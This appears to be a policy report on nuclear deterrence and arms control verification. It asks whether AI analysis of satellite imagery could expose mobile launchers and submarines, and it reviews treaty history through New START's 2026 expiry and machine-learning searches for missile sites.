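# Mutual assured destruction and arms control verification: does AI-enabled monitoring strengthen or weaken deterrence?

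## What does mutual assured destruction require, and what does verification do?

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when each of two nuclear-armed states can inflict unacceptable damage on the other even after absorbing a first strike. A nuclear attack would then be suicidal, and deterrence depends on both governments knowing this. The idea developed in the United States during the 1960s, as the Soviet arsenal grew, and it still frames most discussion of relations among the nuclear powers. From 1972, Washington and Moscow signed a series of arms control treaties limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, and each side checked the other's compliance, at first from a distance.

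As US secretary of defense, Robert McNamara (1967) described assured destruction in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". The ability had to be real, and a potential attacker had to believe in it. McNamara estimated that 400 warheads of about a megaton each, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 warheads, so an attacker would have had to eliminate over four-fifths of them to keep retaliation below that level.

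MAD describes a relationship between two arsenals and can exist regardless of either government's war plans. The strategist Donald Brennan coined the acronym in 1969 as a criticism. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* reports that General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, doubted that the military had ever espoused MAD as a doctrine. The magazine reports elsewhere that most US weapons were aimed at Soviet forces and only 18% at cities and industry. Attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities are called counterforce. A state can plan for counterforce and still be in a MAD relationship, as long as its attack would leave the opponent with enough to retaliate.

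Deterrence therefore depends on the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that should survive an attack and remain usable for retaliation. Owning warheads does not guarantee such a force. Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in his 1959 essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine), insisting that deterrence has stringent requirements and that the balance is not automatic.

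A related idea is first-strike stability, in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. War is still possible, but according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it should come only from a deliberate choice, not from pressure to strike before the other side does. That pressure can grow, because a government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to fire them early, and a rival who knows this has a reason to fire even earlier.

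*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that stability depends more on the types of weapons and how states base them than on the total number, and that cuts alone could make it worse. Missiles with several warheads are the classic example. If an attacker must use two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile, it destroys more warheads than it uses when that missile carries three, but fewer when it carries one. The US Minuteman III, a land-based intercontinental missile, originally carried three warheads and now carries one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

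### How nuclear forces survive

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, name hardening, concealment and redundancy as three strategies for protecting weapons from attack. States combine them differently in each of the four main basing modes.

A silo is a reinforced underground launch tube. Silo locations are often public, and Wu (2013) points out in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that anyone can see US and Russian silos on Google Earth. The missile inside survives because only a very close explosion will destroy it, although gains in accuracy have eroded that protection. Having many silos also helps, because an attacker has to hit each one separately. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman missiles and 450 silos. A state can also launch on warning, firing its retaliatory missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. Wu considers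 this dangerous because the alarm could be false.

Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles, survive by moving so that an attacker does not know where they are. Russia and China have them on their roads. The United States does not, because people would not tolerate nuclear missiles driving around their cities, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. In Wu's view, launchers that moved constantly and at random could assure retaliation, but few states manage this. Weaker states usually keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime and send them out for training or in a crisis, so a surprise attack might hit them there.

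Missile submarines are nuclear-powered submarines armed with nuclear ballistic missiles, and they depend entirely on concealment for protection. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound, which the ocean distorts, and modern boats are very quiet. In September 2022, 981 of the 1,420 US warheads counted under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, were on submarine missiles. The United States has 14 of these submarines, and the 12 in operation carry around 1,000 warheads, so a single boat that an attacker misses could retaliate with roughly 80. Submarines in port are not concealed, which is why Wu's condition for assured retaliation at sea is at least one very quiet boat on patrol at all times.

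Bombers are easy to destroy on a runway, so to survive, their crews must scatter to other airfields or take off before the warheads arrive. Commanders can call them back if the crisis passes, an advantage that the Congressional Research Service (2021) noted in an earlier edition of its primer. Getting away in time depends on warning, which is why the United States kept about 40% of its 600 long-range bombers on high alert in 1967.

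### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A simple model shows how hard it is to destroy a whole force. Suppose a state has N launchers, and an attacker finds each one with probability f and destroys each one it finds with probability k. The chance of destroying any given launcher is then fk. On average, N(1 − fk) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is (fk)^N.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (fk) | Expected survivors of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Expected survivors of 10 | Chance that none of 10 survives |
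|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it should expect five to survive and has a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. At 99% per launcher, the expected number of survivors falls to one and the chance of destroying them all rises to 37%. The attacker needs about 99.3% per launcher for an even chance of leaving none. A force of ten launchers is far more exposed, which is why redundancy helps a deterrent survive.

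An attacker can raise k more easily than f, by assigning more weapons to each target. If one warhead destroys a located launcher with probability 0.95, two independent warheads destroy it with probability 0.9975. Extra warheads don't help against a launcher that nobody has found, unless the attacker blankets whole regions with explosions. If f is 0.95, an average of five launchers in a hundred survive even if every located launcher is destroyed. This is why so much of the argument about AI and deterrence concerns finding launchers.

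Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which may not be true in practice. One intelligence breakthrough, such as access to the network that reports every launcher's position, could expose the whole force at once. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker has such access and can destroy everything, and fk is otherwise 0.95, the expected number of survivors among 100 launchers falls only from 5 to 4.5, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to more than 10%. Dependence can also favor the defender, since a decoy that fools the attacker's software once may fool it everywhere.

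A second-strike force needs more than survival. Nikita Lalwani, who spoke on the same podcast as Winter-Levy, listed two other ways to undermine retaliation: disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and building missile defenses strong enough to stop the remaining weapons. The formula includes neither, though either could reduce the damage that a given number of surviving weapons could do.

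Experts have long disagreed about how many nuclear weapons must survive a first strike to deter one. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Daryl Press divides them into optimists, who think even a small probability of terrible retaliation will deter most rational leaders, and pessimists, who think deterrence must also hold against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly all nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, took the attacker's point of view and wrote, in a passage Wu quotes, that thermonuclear weapons demand a kill rate very near 100% for safety.

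For decades, China was the main exception. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled nuclear exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1984 and with the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that in each case China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu infers that Beijing set a very low bar for effective deterrence and relied on first-strike uncertainty, the attacker's doubt about whether it could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons. No country attacked China in those years, which fits this reading but is weak evidence for it, because perhaps none wanted to.

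### The tools of verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an arms control agreement. Its purposes are "to detect, to deter and to build confidence", according to the title of Ola Dahlman's article in *Arms control verification* (2010), a journal issue from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat, so its rival has less reason to fear breakout, a rapid build-up beyond treaty limits before the other side can respond.

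The tools are fairly standard, and the same institute's handbook, *Coming to Terms with Security*, covers most of them. In a declaration, a state lists its weapons, facilities and delivery systems. Notifications report changes to that list, sometimes in advance. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used to monitor the agreement without entering the other state's territory. In on-site inspections, inspectors visit bases or factories. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation* distinguishes baseline inspections, which establish what is there at the start, from routine visits and from challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating.

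These methods work best in combination. If a country declares nine launchers at a base and a satellite image shows eleven, the other side can ask about the discrepancy, and a notification or an inspection may settle it. Without the declaration, the image would prove very little.

Negotiators added verification tools as the treaties became more ambitious. SALT I, the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, relied on national technical means, according to the Russian research institute PIR Center (2020). The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles and introduced inspections. START I, signed in 1991, provided for 12 types of inspection, continuous observation of mobile missile production, notifications, and the exchange of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The parties also promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use concealment that impedes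 verification, and they exchanged the geographic coordinates of their forces.

Such openness has to be tolerable to the state providing it. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, treats acceptability to all parties as a requirement, alongside feasibility and effectiveness. Wu argued in 2013 that disclosing silo locations would weaken China's deterrence because its force depended on an attacker not knowing where the weapons were.

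### From detection to destruction

Satellites do much of the monitoring. Optical satellites, one of the two main kinds, take photographs, which are easy to interpret but require daylight and reasonably clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions exist about 30% of the time over land. They checked the weather at two US submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at the same time for less than 1% of the year.

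Radar satellites send out their own signal and work at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses the satellite's motion to simulate a much larger antenna, which produces a detailed image of the ground. Moving-target indication, another radar technique, detects moving vehicles by the slight frequency shift in the pulses they reflect.

After collecting an image, an attacker has to detect an object in it, identify the object as a missile launcher rather than a fuel truck or a decoy, and track its position continuously. A weapon then has to arrive while that position is still correct. Machine learning is used mainly in the middle of this sequence, where software sorts through far more imagery and signals than human analysts could examine and picks out the objects of interest.

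Satellites' ability to track a launcher, rather than just detect it, depends on revisit time, the interval between successive observations of the same place. Planet, a US company, had 21 SkySat satellites that passed over a given target six times a day on average when Fetter and Sankaran wrote. Evenly spaced passes would leave four-hour gaps, in which a launcher driving at 30 kilometers an hour could travel 120 kilometers. Errors also accumulate across steps. If detection, identification and tracking each succeed 98% of the time, f is about 0.94, and about six launchers in a hundred escape before anyone fires.

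A treaty monitor has an easier job than an attacker. It needs to count weapons, and it can take weeks to do so. It can also succeed by finding a single violation, whereas the attacker has to find every weapon. If a state hides ten illegal launchers and the monitor has a 30% chance of spotting each, it has a 97% chance of spotting at least one, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of spotting all ten. The same sensors might therefore be good enough for verification but useless for a disarming strike, though the monitor must still show that the launcher it found is illegal.

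Two hypotheses differ on whether that gap will last. The first is that monitoring reassures. Fetter and Sankaran set out the argument that better observation makes nuclear postures more predictable and worst-case guesses less likely to drive an arms race, because it becomes easier to follow the development of new weapons, the number and status of existing ones, and compliance with treaties.

On the other view, monitoring exposes nuclear forces to attack. Press argues that better sensors, more computing power and AI are making it harder for crews to hide launchers and submarines. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiating team for New START, warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and big-data analysis may leave states unable to guarantee a nuclear response. Fetter and Sankaran also take this possibility seriously, and they argue that the danger begins well short of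 continuous tracking. An adversary that can see launchers preparing to leave their garrison, or submarines preparing to leave port, may conclude that it has a few hours to strike them before they disperse.

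## Does mutual assured destruction depend on verified arms control?

The value of better monitoring to deterrence depends partly on how much deterrence needs verified treaties. Since February 2026, the United States and Russia have had no treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. On one view, they have lost little, because MAD rests on forces that can survive an attack, and it existed before any treaty did. On another, verified limits keep MAD stable by discouraging worst-case planning, capping the warheads available to attack the other side's nuclear forces and, from 1972 to 2002, restricting missile defenses.

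These views conflict less than they seem to. Whether MAD exists depends on what would survive a first strike. Each side's knowledge of the other's forces has much more effect on how much they spend on MAD and how nervously they watch each other than on whether it exists.

### Deterrence before the treaties

In his 1967 speech, McNamara said that the United States and the Soviet Union each already had an assured destruction capability against the other. No treaty then limited either side's strategic weapons. SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defenses, came five years later.

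Treaty coverage has had gaps since then. SALT I's limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977, and the US Senate never ratified the successor agreement, SALT II. There was also a fourteen-month gap between the end of START I in December 2009 and the start of New START in February 2011. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) note that the common description of 2026 as the first time since 1972 that nothing has limited the two arsenals depends on counting the ABM Treaty.

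Deterrence held through both gaps, though the first is weaker evidence than it looks. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, recount that Washington and Moscow observed SALT II's provisions until 1986 anyway, checking each other through satellites and other intelligence rather than on-site inspections. Deterrence evidently does not need a treaty in legal force. Since 1972, however, it has never gone long without some shared understanding about the size of arsenals.

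Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda, an analyst of nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, want a new agreement, but they accept most of the argument that MAD depends on survivable forces. They write that the United States and Russia both have retaliatory forces that ensure MAD, so a build-up would bring neither side any tangible strategic advantage. They also expect the loss of verified limits to cause worst-case planning and perhaps an arms race. These claims are compatible because a government may build weapons it does not need if it fears that its rival is building them too.

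### What verified limits add

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made the classic case for arms control, which they defined broadly as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. Reducing the number of weapons was only one method. The cooperation could also be informal, with each side holding back as long as the other did.

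McNamara's speech is some of the best evidence that states build larger arsenals when they don't know what their rivals plan to build. In 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but had the industry to build many more. US officials did not know whether it would, so they prepared for the worst plausible case and ordered large numbers of land-based Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris missiles. McNamara said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He also thought that the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

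A warhead cap also limits counterforce attacks, which matters most for the parts of a force whose location is known. An attacker who assigned two warheads to each of the 450 US missile silos would use 900 of the 1,550 that New START allowed, leaving 650 for airfields, submarine bases and command posts, and for deterring other countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add up to about 700 warheads to its existing missiles, which would raise the remainder to as much as about 1,350.

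Skeptics reply that states likely to fight each other will not accept meaningful arms limits, so only states with little to fear from each other will agree to them. The strategist Colin Gray made this argument in *House of Cards* (1992). Recent events partly support it. Russia suspended its participation in New START over US support for Ukraine, and China suspended strategic stability talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. But Washington and Moscow agreed to SALT I during the Vietnam War, in which they backed opposite sides. As far as the US government could tell, Russia also stayed at or near New START's numerical limits while it fought Ukrainian forces armed by the United States.

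### Why the ABM Treaty limited defenses

The reasoning behind a treaty that stops countries from defending themselves is that a defense too weak to stop a full attack may still stop what remains of a force that has been struck first.

Suppose a state has 200 interceptors, each with an even chance of destroying the warhead it engages. In an all-out attack by 1,500 warheads, the interceptors would stop about 100, and 1,400 would get through. If the state instead struck first and left its rival with 100 usable warheads, it could fire two interceptors at each, and only about 25 would get through. The interceptors offer almost no protection against a surprise attack, but they make launching one more attractive. A rival that sees this has a reason to build more missiles or to fire them early.

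The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. New START did not limit missile defense, although its preamble acknowledged the "interrelationship between strategic offensive arms and strategic defensive arms" (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*).

MAD outlived the ABM Treaty, which supports the view that treaties are dispensable, but the treaty's end led to more competition over ways to get through defenses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Vladimir Putin has said that Russia's newest delivery systems are meant to counter US missile defenses. They include a heavy intercontinental missile, a hypersonic glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an autonomous underwater vehicle, and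 the last two fell outside New START. Russia might have built some of these anyway, and Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. Still, no treaty limit on defenses remained to reassure Moscow, and the dispute has resumed over Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States now plans.

### What counts as effective verification?

No verification system catches every violation, so US officials have considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, explained this standard to the Senate in 1988, when it was considering the INF Treaty.

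Under this standard, verification is effective if the other side can notice cheating and respond before the cheater gains a significant advantage. Suppose that 600 extra warheads would be significant and that the cheater can deploy 100 a month, so it needs six months. If the other side takes two months to notice and three to respond, it has a month to spare. If it takes four months to notice, its response comes a month too late.

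Monitoring can reveal a violation long before it has any military effect, even if compliance takes years. This happened with a Soviet early warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help to guide a missile defense. US satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction in 1983. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar, which had never entered service.

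The hard part of the standard is deciding which violations are militarily significant, and that depends mostly on the victim's second-strike force. Suppose one side exceeded New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by 10%, or 155 warheads. This hypothetical excess is far larger than any the US government has alleged.

Those 155 extra warheads would change very little against the United States. Russia could already attack every US silo without breaking the limit, and more warheads would not help it find submarines. If eight US submarines were at sea with about 80 warheads each, some 640 warheads would be out of reach. That is more than the 400 McNamara thought sufficient, although each has a much lower yield than the one megaton he assumed.

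Suppose an attacker aims the same 155 warheads at a country that has no submarines on patrol and 100 launchers, all of which the attacker can locate. The attacker could assign two warheads to each of 55 launchers and one to each of the other 45. If each warhead has a 95% chance of destroying its target, only about two launchers would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be roughly 9%. A violation that hardly affects the United States could therefore nearly disarm this country.

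Even in this case, the smaller country is in danger mainly because the attacker knows where its launchers are, and a perfectly verified warhead limit between two other states would not change that. A state with 1,550 legal warheads could take 155 from other targets and carry out the same attack without violating the limit. The extra warheads would matter if the state wanted to keep all 1,550 aimed at a bigger rival.

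Survivable forces make verification easier. When a second-strike force is hard to find, only a very large violation matters, and a very large violation takes longer and is easier to see. If AI made launchers and submarines easier to locate, smaller violations would matter, and verification would have to become faster and more precise to provide the same reassurance.

### How fast could either side break out?

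Much of the worry about New START's end concerns uploading, or putting stored warheads on existing missiles and bombers. Uploading is faster than building new missiles and hard to detect by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads the United States and Russia could each add this way.

| Force | Extra US warheads | How quickly the United States could add them | Extra Russian warheads |
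|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Slowly, with heavy demands on staff and money | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 realistically; 800 to 900 in theory | Many months, as each boat returns to port | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 available | Days or weeks | Hundreds |

If both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers could carry, both arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists considers this highly unlikely. Filling every submarine missile would make it harder to launch a small strike, because each missile fired would carry a full load. Nuclear weapons loaded on bombers would be more exposed to accidents and terrorists. Putting three warheads on a Minuteman missile would make its silo a better target.

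New START addressed this danger by limiting launchers as well as warheads. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. A third limit capped deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers at 800 in total, so neither side could keep a large reserve ready for quick expansion. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, so uploading remained possible.

Loading more weapons onto bombers is the fastest option, and it was also the least visible in the treaty's own figures. New START counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States deployed 1,770 warheads in 2025 and Russia 1,718. Both estimates exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 largely because of this counting rule, so they do not imply that either country cheated on a large scale.

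### New START without inspections

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It entered into force in February 2011, and its limits applied from February 2018. In the treaty's last years, its limits remained while the verification system collapsed, so it offers some evidence of what verification had contributed.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. On February 21, 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. A week later Russia stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required, and the United States responded by withholding its own. Russia did not use the treaty's withdrawal clause and promised to respect the numerical limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) interprets the suspension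 as an attempt to gain leverage over Western support for Ukraine rather than a rejection of arms control in general.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, expresses "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. It adds that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department could not certify that Russia was complying, but it concluded that the violations did not threaten US national security and that no dangerous strategic imbalance existed.

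By Nitze's standard, this was a success, because more than four years after inspections stopped, US intelligence could still rule out a large violation, and a small one would not have been militarily significant. The Federation of American Scientists notes that even the finding of a possible small excess came from national technical means.

The State Department did not consider remote monitoring an adequate replacement. Satellites can count silos and submarines but have trouble determining how many warheads a missile carries. Under the treaty, Russia had declared the number of warheads on missiles at each base, and inspectors could check one missile of their choice on each visit, up to ten a year. Ten is a small sample of several hundred missiles, but Russian officials could not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false declaration was risky. The department acknowledged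 that restoring these measures would not have removed all uncertainty.

The result is limited evidence of how well monitoring works. Russia said it intended to stay within the limits, so it was probably not trying hard to deceive US intelligence. US analysts could also draw on years of declarations and inspections, which become less useful as Russia moves warheads and replaces missiles. A similar finding ten years after the last inspection would be much stronger evidence.

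Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, drew a different lesson in *Next Steps in Arms Control?* (2025). Dodge objected to making it the priority to preserve a failed agreement while Russia violated it, and argued that the United States should concentrate on helping to defeat Russia in Ukraine. Nitze's standard does not really answer this criticism. A violation too small to affect the military balance can still show that a government does not take its obligations seriously, and if it goes unpunished, that government may expect to get away with more next time.

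### Since the treaty expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to its central limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and on the day the treaty ended he said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Six days later, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

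It is unclear whether the United States made any promise in return. The news site Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the discussions, but US officials did not. Later in February, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said "I know of no such agreement" and that the decision was still the president's, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026).

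Schelling and Halperin would have recognized this sort of restraint, in which each side holds back because the other appears to. It is weak because the two sides may not agree on what they are restraining. Lewis observed that an informal deal would have neither definitions nor verification, so each government could decide what counts as a deployed weapon. He said he would not be surprised if US submarines returned to port and left again with more warheads, and that the Russians would not know.

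No public evidence establishes that either side has uploaded warheads, but US officials have said the United States could. After New START expired, US Air Force Global Strike Command said it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on Minuteman missiles and restore nuclear capability to the whole B-52 bomber fleet, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Each Minuteman still carried one warhead at that point. Congress had already provided $62 million to begin reopening the four launch tubes that the Navy had disabled on each submarine to comply with the treaty.

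In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said that Washington had not announced an increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserve quickly, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026) reports. Worst-case planning can begin this way, when one side reacts to what the other is able to do before knowing whether it has done it. Russia may also be better placed for a race to upload warheads. Rose Gottemoeller told a Senate committee in February that Russia could sprint ahead in uploading if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began to expand.

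Ten months of apparent restraint do not show that the treaty was unnecessary. Both countries had planned their modernization programs assuming that neither would exceed New START's limits, and just loading more warheads onto submarines would take many months. If the end of verified limits causes a build-up, most of it would probably come later.

Diplomacy has produced little so far. In September, Kremlin spokesman Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" because they would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, but their 2026 review conference failed, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022.

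Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on November 19, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had declared in 1985, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The text published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains nothing else on nuclear weapons, and no limits or provisions for exchanging data.

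Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders gave no timetable for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply. China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026), International Crisis Group analyst William Yang says that Beijing avoided committing to a negotiation it considers unfair.

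As of late 2025, Washington and Moscow were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. But to count the other's warheads and launchers, each now depends on its own satellites and other intelligence, and on how well its analysts and software interpret the data.

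## What can AI find in satellite images and other monitoring data?

AI is good at finding large, fixed installations in satellite images and at detecting changes at places analysts already watch. It is much less reliable at searching a whole country for a few vehicles, because even a very accurate detector will produce far more false alarms than real finds in such a search. In the public record, AI has so far mainly saved analysts time, and there is less evidence that it finds things they would have missed.

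Saving that time matters because images have become so plentiful. Political scientist Amy Zegart reports in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022) that the price of a commercial satellite image has fallen from nearly $4,000 to as little as $10. The sharpest commercial images have a resolution of about 30 centimeters, compared with 12 meters for the first satellite in CORONA, the US spy program that began in 1960.

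### How a search works

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes every step of an early search by a University of Missouri team for air-defense missile sites along China's southeast coast. The sites are military, rare and scattered over a large area, so the search is a reasonable test of the method even though they are not nuclear forces.

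The team began by collecting commercial optical images, with a resolution of about one meter, of about 94,000 square kilometers of land, slightly more than the area of Portugal. It left out about 5,000 square kilometers for which only coarser images were available.

Next, because a detector can only examine a small picture at a time, software cut the images into about 66,000 tiles and then into 19.7 million windows, each 256 meters across. Neighboring windows overlapped by 75% so that a site cut off by the edge of one would appear whole in another.

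The detector was a neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from labeled examples. The team had only 94 examples of Chinese sites outside the search area, plus 376 pictures of nearby land without a site. To create more training examples, the team rotated, mirrored and shifted each picture and made black-and-white copies, producing 9,504 versions of each original. The network had already learned general visual features from 1.2 million ordinary photographs.

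The network scored each window on how likely it was to contain a missile site. The team kept the 9,278 windows that scored at least 99%. Several windows often showed the same object, so another program merged neighboring detections into 2,079 candidates and ranked them. Together the candidates covered about 136 square kilometers, or 0.15% of the area searched.

Many systems then classify what they have found, for example by sorting aircraft into types. The Missouri network had only two categories, site and not a site, so people reviewed each candidate and accepted or rejected it.

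### What the Missouri search found

The area contained 16 air-defense sites. Four people with no experience of satellite imagery reviewed the detector's candidates in 42 minutes on average. Three students with about 700 hours of experience each, searching by eye without the detector, needed about 57 hours to cover the same area. The detector therefore made the human part of the search 81 times faster.

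Both groups scored about 90% on F1, a measure of accuracy that combines the share of real sites found with the share of reported sites that are real. The beginners found 11 to 15 of the 16 sites, and the experienced students found 12 to 15.

The computers took about 13 hours to process the images, and people spent 42 minutes reviewing the output. Zegart mistakenly gives the 42 minutes as the computer's time. Thirteen hours is still quick for finding a building, but it would be slow for finding a vehicle that might drive away.

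Both the software and one of its human reviewers missed real sites. The network gave one real site a score of 99.999%, but no neighboring window scored highly, so the merging program discarded the detection as a false alarm and no reviewer saw it. One of the beginners also rejected four real sites that the software had correctly flagged. The search by eye had already found two sites missing from the team's reference list, one of them facing Taiwan, so the detector was not needed to discover them.

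Three years later, the same group searched the same stretch of coast again. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) used a newer network and added detectors for the parts of a site: launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles. A candidate site with none of these parts nearby was probably a false alarm.

| Method | Candidates left for people to review | Real sites among them | Share of candidates that were real |
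|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 2,079 | 15 of 16 | 0.7% |
| 2020 network | 354 | 16 of 16 | 4.5% |
| 2020 network with checks for parts, tuned to keep every site | 55 | 16 of 16 | 29% |
| 2020 network with checks for parts, tuned to minimize errors | 26 | 15 of 16 | 58% |

The last two rows show the usual trade-off, in which stricter settings removed most of the remaining false alarms but missed a real site. The same settings would probably do less well on another coast, because the team tried more than 200 combinations of methods and reported the ones that did best on these 16 sites. But both networks are old, and current ones should be able to do better.

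### Why rare objects produce so many false alarms

Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector that is right 99% of the time would still make about 88,000 errors when scanning 10,000 square kilometers in small windows. Analysts who have to dismiss thousands of errors get tired and stop trusting the software.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real targets that it flags, and its specificity is the share of empty image tiles that it does not flag. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%, and satellite images of a country are divided into 10 million tiles, of which 100 contain mobile missile launchers. The detector flags 99 of those 100 tiles, but it also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 empty ones. That is about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one detection in a hundred is a launcher.

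Now suppose analysts run the same detector over 1,000 tiles at the country's declared bases, and 500 of them contain launchers. It flags 495 tiles with launchers and an average of 0.5 empty tiles, so about 99.9% of its detections are correct.

| Search | Tiles | Tiles with launchers | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 10,000,000 | 100 | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
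| Whole country, with a second independent check of the same quality | 10,000,000 | 100 | 98 | About 10 | 91% |
| Declared bases | 1,000 | 500 | 495 | 0.5 | 99.9% |

The first and last rows use the same software, but the results differ because launchers are common at the bases and extremely rare in the country as a whole. Checking known places is therefore far easier than searching a country, and when a state declares where its launchers are, detections at those places become more trustworthy. But we can't tell from a clean result at the declared bases whether launchers are hidden elsewhere.

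A second check helps enormously in the table because I have assumed, unrealistically, that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

In practice, a long fuel truck that looks like a launcher in a photograph may also look like one on radar, so more of the false alarms would remain.

People can also rule out false alarms, sometimes quickly. The Missouri beginners spent a little over a second on each candidate, and at that pace one person could check 10,000 false alarms in about three and a half hours. But air-defense sites are easy to recognize from above because they typically have four to six launch pads arranged in a ring. Telling a covered launcher from a heavy truck may require a sharper image or a second source, and the vehicle may have moved by the time either arrives.

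### Watching places that are already known

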